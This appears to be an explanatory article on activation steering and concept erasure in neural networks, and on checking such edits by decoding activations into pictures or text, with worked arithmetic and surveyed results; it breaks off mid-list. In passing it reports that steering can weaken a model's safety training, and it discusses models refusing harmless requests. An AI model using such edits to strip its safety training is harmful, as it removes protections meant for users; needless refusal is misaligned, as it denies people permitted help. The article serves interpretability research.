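# Checking activation edits by decoding them back into images or text

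## What an activation edit is and what decoding it could show

An activation edit is a deliberate change to the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. It happens while the network runs and doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. Researchers use such edits to make a language model answer more briefly or refuse more requests, to remove information about gender from a text representation, or to find out which internal quantities a model relies on. They usually judge an edit by what the model does next. Less commonly, they decode the edited numbers back into a picture, a sentence or a description, and compare it with the result of decoding the unedited numbers the same way.

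### Activations and how people read them

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers and computes another. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language model as turning words into long lists of numbers, then turning those back into words. A language model has one activation per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), and many image models have one for every patch of the picture. The target model is the network whose activations researchers edit, and the encoder is the part of it that turns an input into the activation of interest.

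Most current language models are transformers, and their layers share a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, in essence, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (MLP output)

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP, a small network, transforms each token's numbers separately. Because every layer adds to the same total, a vector that someone adds at layer 8 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

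An edit usually targets a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise", and they allow for concepts that people have no name for. The standard tool for finding a concept is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the concept from the activation. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) starts from this criticism. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, people work out what each feature stands for only afterwards, by inspecting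 it.

### The main edits

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses an encoder that turns a short biography into an activation of three numbers: a gender number (high for women), a count of other women in the text, and a profession number (high for nurses, low for engineers). One man's biography gives h = (1, 2, 3). In real activations, a single position often responds to several unrelated concepts.

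The commonest edit adds a steering vector:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses this form at a chosen layer and token position. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) computes v as the average activation over inputs that have the concept minus the average over inputs that lack it. If women's biographies average (4, 1, 5) and men's average (1, 1, 1), then v = (3, 0, 4), and α = 1 gives h' = (4, 2, 7). The profession number has more than doubled because the women in this sample were more often nurses, and v includes every average difference between the two groups.

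A single pair of examples is a worse basis for a steering vector, because the two can differ in more than the intended concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. The choice of source text also matters, so a concept has no single steering vector. Ye and colleagues kept the injection procedure the same and found an average success rate of 48% with activations from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, against 20% with activations averaged over answers that display it.

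To remove a direction instead of adding one, researchers project it out:

h' = h − ⟨h, s⟩s

where s is v rescaled to length 1 and ⟨h, s⟩ is the dot product. The vector (3, 0, 4) has length 5, so s = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product with (1, 2, 3) is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, and the edit subtracts 3s = (1.8, 0, 2.4), which leaves (−0.8, 2, 0.6). The rescaling is essential. With the raw v in the formula the dot product would be 15, and the edit would subtract (45, 0, 60).

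Researchers often compare activations before and after an edit by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for activations at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The steered activation (4, 2, 7) is 5 units from the original and has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with it, while the projected activation is only 3 units away but has a cosine similarity of 0.60.

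A gentler edit shrinks the component. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, split an image model's activation φ into parts φ_i, one per concept plus a remainder, and keep a quarter of the part they want to study:

φ' = Σ_{i≠c} φ_i + 0.25·φ_c

On the toy activation this gives (−0.35, 2, 1.2). Shrinking a component worked better for them than enlarging it. They suspect that enlarging can push the activation beyond the sizes their decoder was trained on.

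Concept erasure has a more exact theory. Projecting out the difference of class means makes the two averages equal; in the toy case both land on (0.16, 1, −0.12). Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved what this buys. When the class means coincide, no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, a family that includes the usual training losses, and the converse holds as well. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, reaches that state with the smallest average squared change that any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can manage:

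h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The formula works from right to left. It first subtracts the overall mean μ from h. W then whitens the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions, and P keeps only what covaries with the concept. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from h. For a two-valued concept, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Gaintseva and colleagues show that plain projection is the special case in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

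After LEACE, a linear classifier can sometimes still beat guessing the majority class. The common claim that none can, which *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) also makes, is slightly too strong. Suppose one group scores −1, −1 and 2 on some direction and the other scores 0, 0 and 0. Both average zero, so a linear model fitted in the usual way learns nothing, but a cut-off at −0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that some linear scores can still rank the groups when their means are equal. LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers.

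Erasing a concept is also a different aim from changing its value. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, take toxicity as their case: a model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might produce more of it. Their own edit, MiMiC, moves activations of one class so that their mean and covariance (how the numbers vary, and vary together) match those of the other class:

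h' = μ₁ + A(h − μ₀), with A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2)

μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the old class, and μ₁ and Σ₁ are those of the new one. If the activation is a single number, A is the ratio of the new class's standard deviation to the old one's, so an activation one standard deviation above the old mean moves to one standard deviation above the new mean. If the covariances are equal, A does nothing and MiMiC reduces to adding the difference of means. This is why *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes ordinary mean-difference steering as implicitly assuming equal covariances.

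### Three claims about an edit

People who report a successful edit may be making one or more of three claims. The *output claim* is that the model's output changes as intended. The *encoding claim* is that the activation now encodes a different value of the concept. The *no-side-effects claim* is that nothing else changed.

Suppose that the later layers of the toy encoder continue a biography with "she" when the gender number and the count of other women add up to more than 4, and with "he" otherwise. The original (1, 2, 3) gives "he". An edit to (4, 2, 3) gives "she", and all three claims hold. The steering vector's (4, 2, 7) also gives "she", but it moves the man's profession well towards nursing. An edit to (1, 5, 3) gives "she" by raising the count of other women, and leaves the gender number unchanged. A test that counts pronouns gives all three edits the same score, which supports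 the output claim but doesn't settle the other two. A question about the subject's job would reveal the change of profession, but only if someone thought to ask it.

Something like the third edit occurs in real models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, writing the state down after each move. They then flipped one bit of the state inside the activation and left the written text alone. Because they knew the rule for updating the state, they could check whether the model applied the next move to the flipped value. It did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for control edits made elsewhere in the activation. On the first version, an ordinary steering vector produced similar outputs through a quite different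 edit, reaching its target state 64% of the time. The two changes to the activation had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the state. Shih and colleagues grant that later layers might convert one change into the other, or that the state might be stored in a second place. Their evidence for the bit flip is also behavioural, but it is convincing because the task has a known update rule, which is rarely available for edits to tone or gender.

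An edit can produce the right output through a part of the activation that doesn't affect the output on real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses how this can happen in activation patching, in which researchers copy part of one input's activation into another's. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real input, though later layers would respond if it changed. Copying the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes, and the diagonal direction appears to represent the concept.

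Canby and colleagues tried to test the encoding and no-side-effects claims directly. The value an activation encodes can't be looked up, so they trained separate validation probes, on different data from the probes that guided the edit. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model must fill the gap with a verb, the edit is meant to change the encoded number of the subject from singular to plural. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's prediction and the intended value, so if the probe gives "plural" a probability of 90% after the edit, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes another probe's prediction for a property it should leave alone, here the number of "keys". An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, so selectivity has to be considered together with completeness. Both scores cover only properties for which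 somebody has trained a probe.

### Decoding the edited activation

Decoding does not require such a list in advance. In general form the check is

x' = D(f(E(x)))

where E is the encoder, f the edit and D the decoder, a separate model that turns an activation into something readable. Avitan and colleagues write the same thing for text, with D as an approximate inverse of the encoder. The baseline is the unedited reconstruction D(E(x)), because a decoder makes mistakes of its own even when nobody has edited anything. What counts is the decoded difference, the difference between x' and that baseline.

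For the toy edits, a good decoder would return a woman's biography for (4, 2, 3), a woman's biography with more nursing in it for (4, 2, 7), and a man's biography that mentions several women for (1, 5, 3). In a real example from Avitan and colleagues, the original text describes Barry Wax, a lawyer in Florida. After a male-to-female MiMiC edit, the decoder returned a "Ms. Wax" whose practice included bankruptcy and family law, neither of which the original mentions. The pronoun is the intended change. The new practice areas might come from the edit or from the decoder, and only the baseline can help to separate them. The example also leaves open whether any real input would produce the edited activation, and whether the decoding is evidence independent of the model's behaviour.

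Some decoders return an input that the target model can process. For example, Neukirch and colleagues use an image generator conditioned on the activation. Running the generated image through the target model, a step called re-encoding, shows whether the image reproduces the edited activation.

Other decoders return a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which a language model called the verbalizer writes a text about the activation and a second model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text. The reconstructor is necessary because feeding the description to the target model would produce the activation of a model reading a description, which differs from the activation being described. But a description can cover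 things that are not in the input. For example, after Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme that the model had yet to write.

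## Side effects that edits have had

A decoded difference can contain several changes, and a reader who looks only for the intended one will overlook the others. Researchers have found many unintended changes, almost all of them by running the target model on the same inputs with and without the edit and comparing its behaviour.

Reported side effects fall into six kinds. An edit can change behaviours unrelated to its aim, or make the intended change in situations where it isn't wanted. It can add invented facts to the output or make the text incoherent, and it can lower the model's general ability. On some inputs, it has the opposite of the intended effect. It can also improve a score by a different means than intended, which is the hardest side effect to notice because the improved score looks like success.

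### Changes in other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, edited three small chat models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) with five steering methods. Each edit had one target: refusal, social bias, or hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements. They then tested the edited models on 18 datasets from nine areas, which include reasoning, moral judgement, political opinion and the way a model treats its user. Two measures sum up the results:

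Effectiveness = average, over the target datasets, of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Entanglement = square root of the average, over all other datasets, of (y′ − y)²

Here y is the score before the edit and y′ the score after it, both between 0 and 1. An edit that raises its target score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If the scores on four other datasets change by 0, 0, +0.10 and −0.10, their average change is zero, but the entanglement is √(0.02/4), or about 0.07, because squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling. Squaring also counts unintended improvements as side effects, which is appropriate for testing the claim that an edit has no side effects.

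Social behaviours changed most, with scores worsening by up to 76%. These tests cover flattery, favouring particular brands, talking as if the model were human, and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Edits aimed at refusal lowered the score for everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Edits against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Reasoning stayed almost unchanged, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a researcher who tested only reasoning would have missed the other changes.

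An edit can have side effects even when it doesn't succeed. The edits meant to reduce bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, but they changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen.

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any edit that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) above 0.1. Entanglement often more than doubled without this filter. Even with it, entanglement on social behaviours and on moral and political judgement exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. An edit that changes little on ordinary instructions can therefore still have larger effects elsewhere.

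Another remedy is to apply the edit only to prompts whose activations resemble those it was designed for. For refusal and hallucination, this reduced entanglement compared with unfiltered edits and was similarly or more effective. It worked poorly for bias because bias questions are so similar to ordinary instructions that the edit was also applied to prompts it wasn't meant for.

Knowing what an edit targets isn't enough to predict its side effects. Of two methods aimed at unsupported factual claims in Llama, one made a related fault, errors about a supplied text, less common and the other made it more common. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that unrelated concepts share the same numbers inside an activation. Another possible cause is a correlation in the examples used to build the steering vector, as with the toy vector that pushed a man's biography towards nursing.

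Side effects of this kind also occur in generated stories. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) classifies the events in such stories by attribute. Steering towards the attribute SOCIAL lowered INTERNAL by 7.0 percentage points and WORLD-STATE by 9.8, while steering away from it raised INTERNAL by 11.6. If the attributes compete for the same events, part of this effect arises because a larger share for one leaves a smaller share for the others.

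### The intended change in the wrong place

Language models sometimes ignore a user's document because it contradicts what they learned in training. An edit that makes them follow the document is useful, as long as they still answer from memory when there is no document and aren't misled by one that doesn't answer the question. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods for all of this on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguish three things an edit should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities (general specificity), closely related behaviour (control specificity), and that related behaviour on unusual or misleading inputs (robust specificity).

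One of their questions is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is Arkansas. In the conflicting document the winner is Duke, and the distracting document is about the 1996 championship. These are the results for a mean-difference steering vector on two of the models, before and after the edit:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a conflicting document | 35% → 52% | 55% → 80% |
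| Correct without a document | 49% → 48% | 42% → 40% |
| Correct with a distracting document | 46% → 25% | 25% → 4% |
| Correct on a general knowledge test | 55% → 62% | 62% → 60% |

The edit had its intended effect, barely lowered accuracy on questions without a document, and did no clear harm to general knowledge. But when questions came with a distracting document, accuracy fell by 21 points in both models, and Qwen's had been only 25% before the edit. Accuracy on this test fell by 10 to 25 points for all 20 combinations of model and method.

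Goyal and Daumé included questions without a document among the examples used to make each edit, to preserve the models' ability to answer from memory. This worked when there was no document, but not when the models were given one that didn't answer the question. The most likely explanation is that the edits made the models rely more on any document they were given.

The other case is needless refusal, such as when a model won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A mean-difference vector raised Llama-3.2-3B's answer rate on such requests from 68% to 100%. The safety score on plainly harmful requests stayed within five points of its starting value in 16 of the 20 combinations, so by that test most of the edits were specific. But further tests showed that steering can weaken a model's safety training.

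### Invented facts and broken text

Multiple-choice tests can't show what an edit does to longer text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Each steering vector came from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property: topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity. They varied the strength of the edit from −5 to 5.

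Most of the edits worked at moderate strengths. In news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average sentiment score rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. A prompt that encouraged positive sentiment raised it to 0.27. Toxicity changed little below strength 2, probably because of the models' safety training.

Above a steering strength of 2, the summaries deteriorated in two stages. First the models made up facts that suited the steered property. For example, a summary steered towards positive sentiment might contain good news that isn't in the article. At higher strengths the models repeated a few words associated with the steering vector. Steering sentiment produced more invented facts than steering readability, which is more about style than content. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones.

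Invented facts are more troublesome than loops because they are harder to detect. Anyone reading the output will notice a loop, as will a simple count of repeated words, but a wrong fact in a fluent summary only comes to light when somebody compares the summary with the article. A sentiment classifier may even score the invented fact as a success.

Braun and colleagues also scored the summaries on properties they hadn't steered and found the edits fairly specific, with one exception. Steering the 32-billion-parameter Qwen towards toxicity also made the sentiment more negative, though steering sentiment didn't noticeably change toxicity. This makes sense because toxic text is usually negative, but much negative text isn't toxic. Whether the more negative sentiment counts as a side effect depends on what the person making the edit intended, since someone who wants toxic text presumably expects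 it to be negative.

Weaker edits can avoid the damage, and a prompt can make up for the lost strength. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma needed an edit strength of about 1.5 to reach a score of about 0.5 in either direction, but only 0.5 when a prompt asked for the same sentiment as the edit.

### Loss of general ability

Stronger edits usually do more damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of bringing a concept into a model's answers, including prompting and fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights), on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. Further tests covered knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, bias, truthfulness and safety.

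On the smaller model, a mean-difference vector raised the concept score by 0.31 points and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 points each. A prompt that asked for the concept raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. The most effective activation edit, which learns when to steer more strongly, raised the concept score by 1.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.48. No activation edit on either model had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having larger side effects overall.

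Those figures are for English instructions. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the mean-difference vector had the same 0.31-point effect on the concept, but the losses more than doubled, to 0.61 points in relevance and 0.58 in fluency. The loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods in this comparison, and the loss of fluency for 9. Checking that an edit still works in a new setting therefore doesn't show that its side effects are still small there.

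Some low-strength edits improved scores they weren't meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of these edits, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. A general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to depend on direction, so the steering vectors probably represent other concepts besides the intended one.

Damage can also appear abruptly as an edit gets stronger. Gaintseva and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B from toxicity towards helpfulness and had a judge score the answers on four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics. The score was 8.46 out of 10 without an edit and 8.45 with ordinary steering at strength 3, but it fell to 3.11 at strength 5. Toxicity barely changed, from 0.371 before the edit to 0.369 at strength 3 and 0.380 at strength 5. Their own method, MidSteer, lowered toxicity to 0.281 at its strongest setting, with the score on unrelated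 concepts at 8.48.

In Goyal and Daumé's tests of methods for reducing needless refusal, most methods caused no statistically significant loss of fluency, knowledge or mathematical ability. The exception was a vector trained directly to make the desired answers more probable. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced accuracy on a four-option knowledge test from 62% to 33%, where guessing gives 25%, and on school mathematics from 19% to 2%. The model's safety score on harmful requests rose by five points, but this may have happened because the model was too damaged to give harmful help.

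The language models in these studies have at most 9 billion parameters, except for those in the summarization tests. Braun and colleagues found larger models more robust, so the losses could be smaller in today's leading systems.

### Edits that work backwards

Several earlier studies cited by Braun and colleagues found that steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Such cases are easy to miss in an average. If an edit raises a score by 0.4 on 80 of 100 inputs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other 20, the average gain is 0.24, which looks like a moderate improvement on every input.

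Sometimes an edit makes its target behavior worse on average. Siu and colleagues report the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for 44 combinations of method, target and model. The ratio is negative in nine of them, which means the edit worsened its target. Four of the five methods used against hallucination in Gemma-2-2B had this result, and the fifth had almost no effect. Siu and colleagues had chosen the layer and strength that did best on separate validation data, so careful tuning doesn't rule out making the target worse.

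An edit can also have opposite effects on different datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, Goyal and Daumé found that their directly trained vector raised the share of harmless requests answered from 84% to 88% on one dataset but lowered it from 43% to 22% on a second, harder one.

For one family of edits, the reversal follows from the formula. To replace a concept with its opposite, researchers can subtract the component along the concept's direction s twice:

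h' = h − 2⟨h, s⟩s

Flipping the sign of a component changes 3 to −3, as intended, but also changes −3 to 3. If positive values stand for horses and negative ones for motorcycles, the edit turns horses into motorcycles but also motorcycles into horses.

### Edits to image models

Gaintseva and colleagues showed this with SDXL, a model that generates pictures from text prompts. They edited the activations through which the prompt influences the picture, and used a CLIP score to rate how well each picture matched a given word. After the ordinary switch from horse to motorcycle, pictures from horse prompts matched "motorcycle" better (the score rose from 49.1 to 69.5). But pictures from motorcycle prompts matched "motorcycle" worse (70.7 to 52.9) and "horse" better (51.8 to 68.3). A test with only horse prompts would have missed this side effect.

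MidSteer avoids the problem with a one-way condition. After the edit, activations must vary with the label "horse" in the way they previously varied with the label "motorcycle":

Cov(f(h), horse) = Cov(h, motorcycle)

MidSteer uses the affine map that satisfies this while changing activations as little as possible on average. It turned horses into motorcycles about as well as the ordinary switch, with a match of 68.7, and left the score for motorcycle prompts at 70.7.

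A less obvious side effect appeared in pictures of cows. After the ordinary switch they still matched the word "cow", with a score of 70.9 compared with 72.7 before, but the pictures had changed considerably. Their FID, a distance between two sets of images that is zero when the sets are identical, was 42.7, compared with 23.9 for MidSteer. But MidSteer changed pictures of legislators, which have little to do with horses or motorcycles, slightly more than the ordinary switch did (27.2 compared with 24.6). The word score hardly reflects these changes, and FID measures their size but not their nature, so someone has to look at the pictures to find out what changed.

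Vision-language models take pictures as input and answer questions about them. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, edited three of them, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so that they would report the wrong colour. To turn red into blue, they removed the component of each activation along the red direction r and added the same amount along the blue direction b:

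h' = h − ⟨h, r⟩r + ⟨h, r⟩b

They tried this on 60 photographs, changing each of six colours into each of the others, for 300 edits. With directions computed from average activations, the three models named the new colour 84.7%, 88.4% and 95.7% of the time. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue in an otherwise fluent and relevant text. Each edit was followed only by a question about colour, so the success rates support only the output claim.

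Savietto and colleagues ran a second, stricter test. They made pictures with several coloured shapes and tried to replace one object, such as a red square, with another, such as a blue triangle. They counted an edit as successful only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and reported a third object as before. The success rates were 78.1%, 35.9% and 75.3%. These rates can't be compared with the colour results to measure side effects, because the pictures and edits were different. Each rate also combines all three conditions, so a failure could be a side effect or an edit that didn't work.

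### How a single score hides a side effect

Edits against social bias provide the most direct example of a misleading score. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) compared such edits in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and aggregate metrics masked the difference. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so steering along one of them affects more unrelated behaviours.

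In an invented example of the masking, a model completes 100 sentences, and each completion is stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or unrelated to the stereotype. The score is the number of counter-stereotyped completions.

| Completions | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Unrelated | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| **Score** | **30** | **50** | **50** |

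Both edits raise the score from 30 to 50. Edit A halves the number of stereotypes, while edit B leaves all 40 in place and removes unrelated completions. A more careful score, the share of stereotypes among related completions, can also mislead. It starts at 57% and falls to 29% under edit A and 44% under edit B, even though the model produces as many stereotypes under edit B as before. The problem is visible only when each type of completion is counted separately.

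Averages over several tests have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues combine eleven side effects into one number, scaled so that different tests are comparable. This number is only 0.11 for their most effective activation edit on the smaller Gemma, but at the same setting, relevance to English instructions fell by 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 2, nearly a quarter of the scale. The ranking of methods also changes from one side effect to another, so the method with the best average may be a poor choice for someone who cares mostly about truthfulness, for example.

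Entanglement is less prone to cancelling, because squaring the changes in accuracy stops a gain on one dataset from offsetting a loss on another. Gains and losses within a dataset can still cancel. If an edit makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the dataset adds nothing to the entanglement, although 100 answers have changed. A researcher has to compare the answers question by question to find these changes.

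An edit can also widen the spread of a score. When Braun and colleagues steered the readability of news summaries written by the smallest Llama model, raising the strength from 1 to 2 moved the average score only from 4.94 to 5.40. The spread grew from 2.8 to 5.7, so the readability of individual summaries became much less predictable.

### What a check has to catch

A check on an activation edit, whether it relies on behaviour or on decoding, should be able to detect:

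- changes in behaviours far from the target, including changes that look like improvements;
- the intended change on inputs that resemble the target cases but call for a different response, such as questions with a distracting document;
- invented content in output that is otherwise fluent;
- damage at the strength and in the language in which people will actually use the edit, since a milder trial may show none;
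- single inputs on which the edit works backwards, including inputs that already have the desired property;
- a better score without the intended change, whether because other outputs have disappeared or because the edit works through a pathway that real inputs don't use;
- changes for which nobody has written a test, like the altered cows, or the changes of wording that appear when researchers decode gender edits back into text;
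- the absence of side effects, because some edits are specific, and a check that raises an alarm over every edit is useless.

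## Turning edited image features back into pictures

People could see the altered cows because SDXL generates pictures. An image classifier returns only class probabilities, and an image encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, returns only activations. Researchers need a decoder to turn the edited activations of either kind of model into a picture. Papers on image models often call activations "features". A feature map is a grid of activations, one for each position in the picture.

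### History: from pixel optimization to diffusion decoders

An early method needed no trained decoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the target model's activation came close to a given activation Φ₀. They looked for the picture x that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x) is the activation for x. R(x) is a penalty on unnatural pictures, such as those with extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Without it, the search could end in a pattern of noise that happens to give the right activation. For the 1,000 numbers that one classifier computes just before its class probabilities, they show five visibly different pictures that are practically equivalent for the classifier. A decoded picture is therefore one of many that fit the activation.

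Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to produce the picture in a single pass, which took about 5 milliseconds instead of 6 seconds. Its training minimized squared pixel error, so its ideal output is the average of all natural images that could have produced the activation:

D(φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = φ₀]

If an activation fits a red car and an otherwise identical blue car equally well, the decoder's best output is their average, a purple car that matches neither. More often, averaging blurs some details, showing that the activation doesn't specify them.

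This decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from the last layers of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from those layers were sharper but lost both the colours and the positions. A decoder can't derive an object's position from the general patterns of photographs, so the positions must have been in the activations. A property missing from a decoded picture may therefore still be in the activation.

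A decoder can also add details that the features don't contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded simple hand-designed descriptors of greyscale photographs, the decoder still coloured grass and trees green because it had learned what photographs usually look like, though it occasionally produced a wrong colour. They also decoded altered activations, for example after keeping only the five largest of AlexNet's 1,000 final outputs, or after removing those five.

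Recent decoders are mostly diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Different noise gives different pictures, so these decoders return samples instead of a blurred average. Neukirch and colleagues name a 2022 method by Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent as the closest to their own. The 2022 method decodes a pooled activation, the average over all positions in the picture. Also in 2022, Ramesh and colleagues introduced unCLIP, a diffusion decoder for CLIP. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that Ramesh and colleagues already moved CLIP activations to produce variations of a picture and text-guided edits.

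### How FeatInv decodes a feature map

Neukirch and colleagues built their decoder, FeatInv, for the classifiers ResNet50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2. It uses the last feature map before the classifier averages over positions. In ResNet50, this map is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position.

FeatInv generates the pictures with MiniSD, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and keeps its weights frozen. It first stretches the 7 by 7 feature grid to 32 by 32, and a small network reduces the 2,048 numbers at each position to 320. A trainable copy of parts of the generator then processes this grid and adds its results to those of the frozen original, a design called ControlNet. The connecting layers start at zero, so the copy doesn't affect the generator when training begins. During training, the combined model receives noisy ImageNet photographs along with their feature maps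 and learns to predict the noise. The text prompt is always the same generic request for a detailed, professional image, so information about the particular picture has to come from the feature map.

Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors, and each target model and layer needs its own decoder.

Neukirch and colleagues measured the quality of unedited reconstructions on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class. They decoded the activations into images, re-encoded those images, and took the median cosine similarity to the original activations across positions. They also checked whether the classifier's top prediction for the original photograph was among its top five for the decoded image, or was again the top one (in brackets below). For comparison, they trained decoders on pooled activations, copying the average to every grid position. In the test for the last row, MiniSD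 received only the names of the class and a broader category, without any activation.

| | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, full map | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Cosine similarity, pooled | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| FID, full map | 12.3 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| FID, pooled | 26.4 | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| Class match, full map | 87% (63%) | 94% (76%) | 95% (81%) |
| Class match, pooled | 47% (22%) | 42% (18%) | 47% (23%) |
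| Class match, class name only | 89% (68%) | 92% (71%) | 93% (72%) |

Pooling makes every measure much worse. Pictures decoded from pooled activations often show roughly the right kind of thing, but with a different composition. ConvNeXt's top prediction was the same as for the original picture for only 18% of these decoded pictures. The decoder must cause some of this loss, because the classifiers compute the class from the pooled activation alone.

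The full map does far better, but a cosine similarity of 0.61 is still an angle of about 52 degrees. An edit can easily rotate an activation by less than that, so the decoder's error may be larger than the edit.

A high class-match rate doesn't show that the decoder has preserved the original's pose, background or colours, because a picture that shares only its class with the original can evidently score around 90%. In the last row of the table, MiniSD is given only the class name, and the classifiers recognize its pictures about as often as those decoded from their own activations, or slightly more often in ResNet50's case. Small differences between these rates mean little because they use different labels. The decoded pictures have to match the classifier's prediction for the original photograph, which is sometimes wrong, while the pictures made from the class name have to match the class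 in the prompt.

In another of their results, ResNet50 made the same first prediction for 77% of the pictures decoded from SwinV2's activations, but for only 63% of those decoded from its own. If the match rate measured faithfulness to ResNet50's activations, the pictures decoded from those activations should have scored higher. The rate seems to depend more on how clearly a picture shows its class. That makes it a weak measure for checking edits, since an edit to the background could fail completely or have large side effects without changing the rate.

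### Shrinking one concept with FeatInv-Viz

To find out what a concept inside a classifier stands for, Neukirch and colleagues weaken it and look at the change in the decoded picture. They call this FeatInv-Viz. It works as follows:

1. Shrink the chosen concept's part of the activation to a quarter at every position. Each concept here is a subspace, a set of directions that another method has found without labels.
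2. Decode the original and the edited feature map with the same random seed, so that both pictures start from the same noise. Repeat this with new seeds until there are five pairs.
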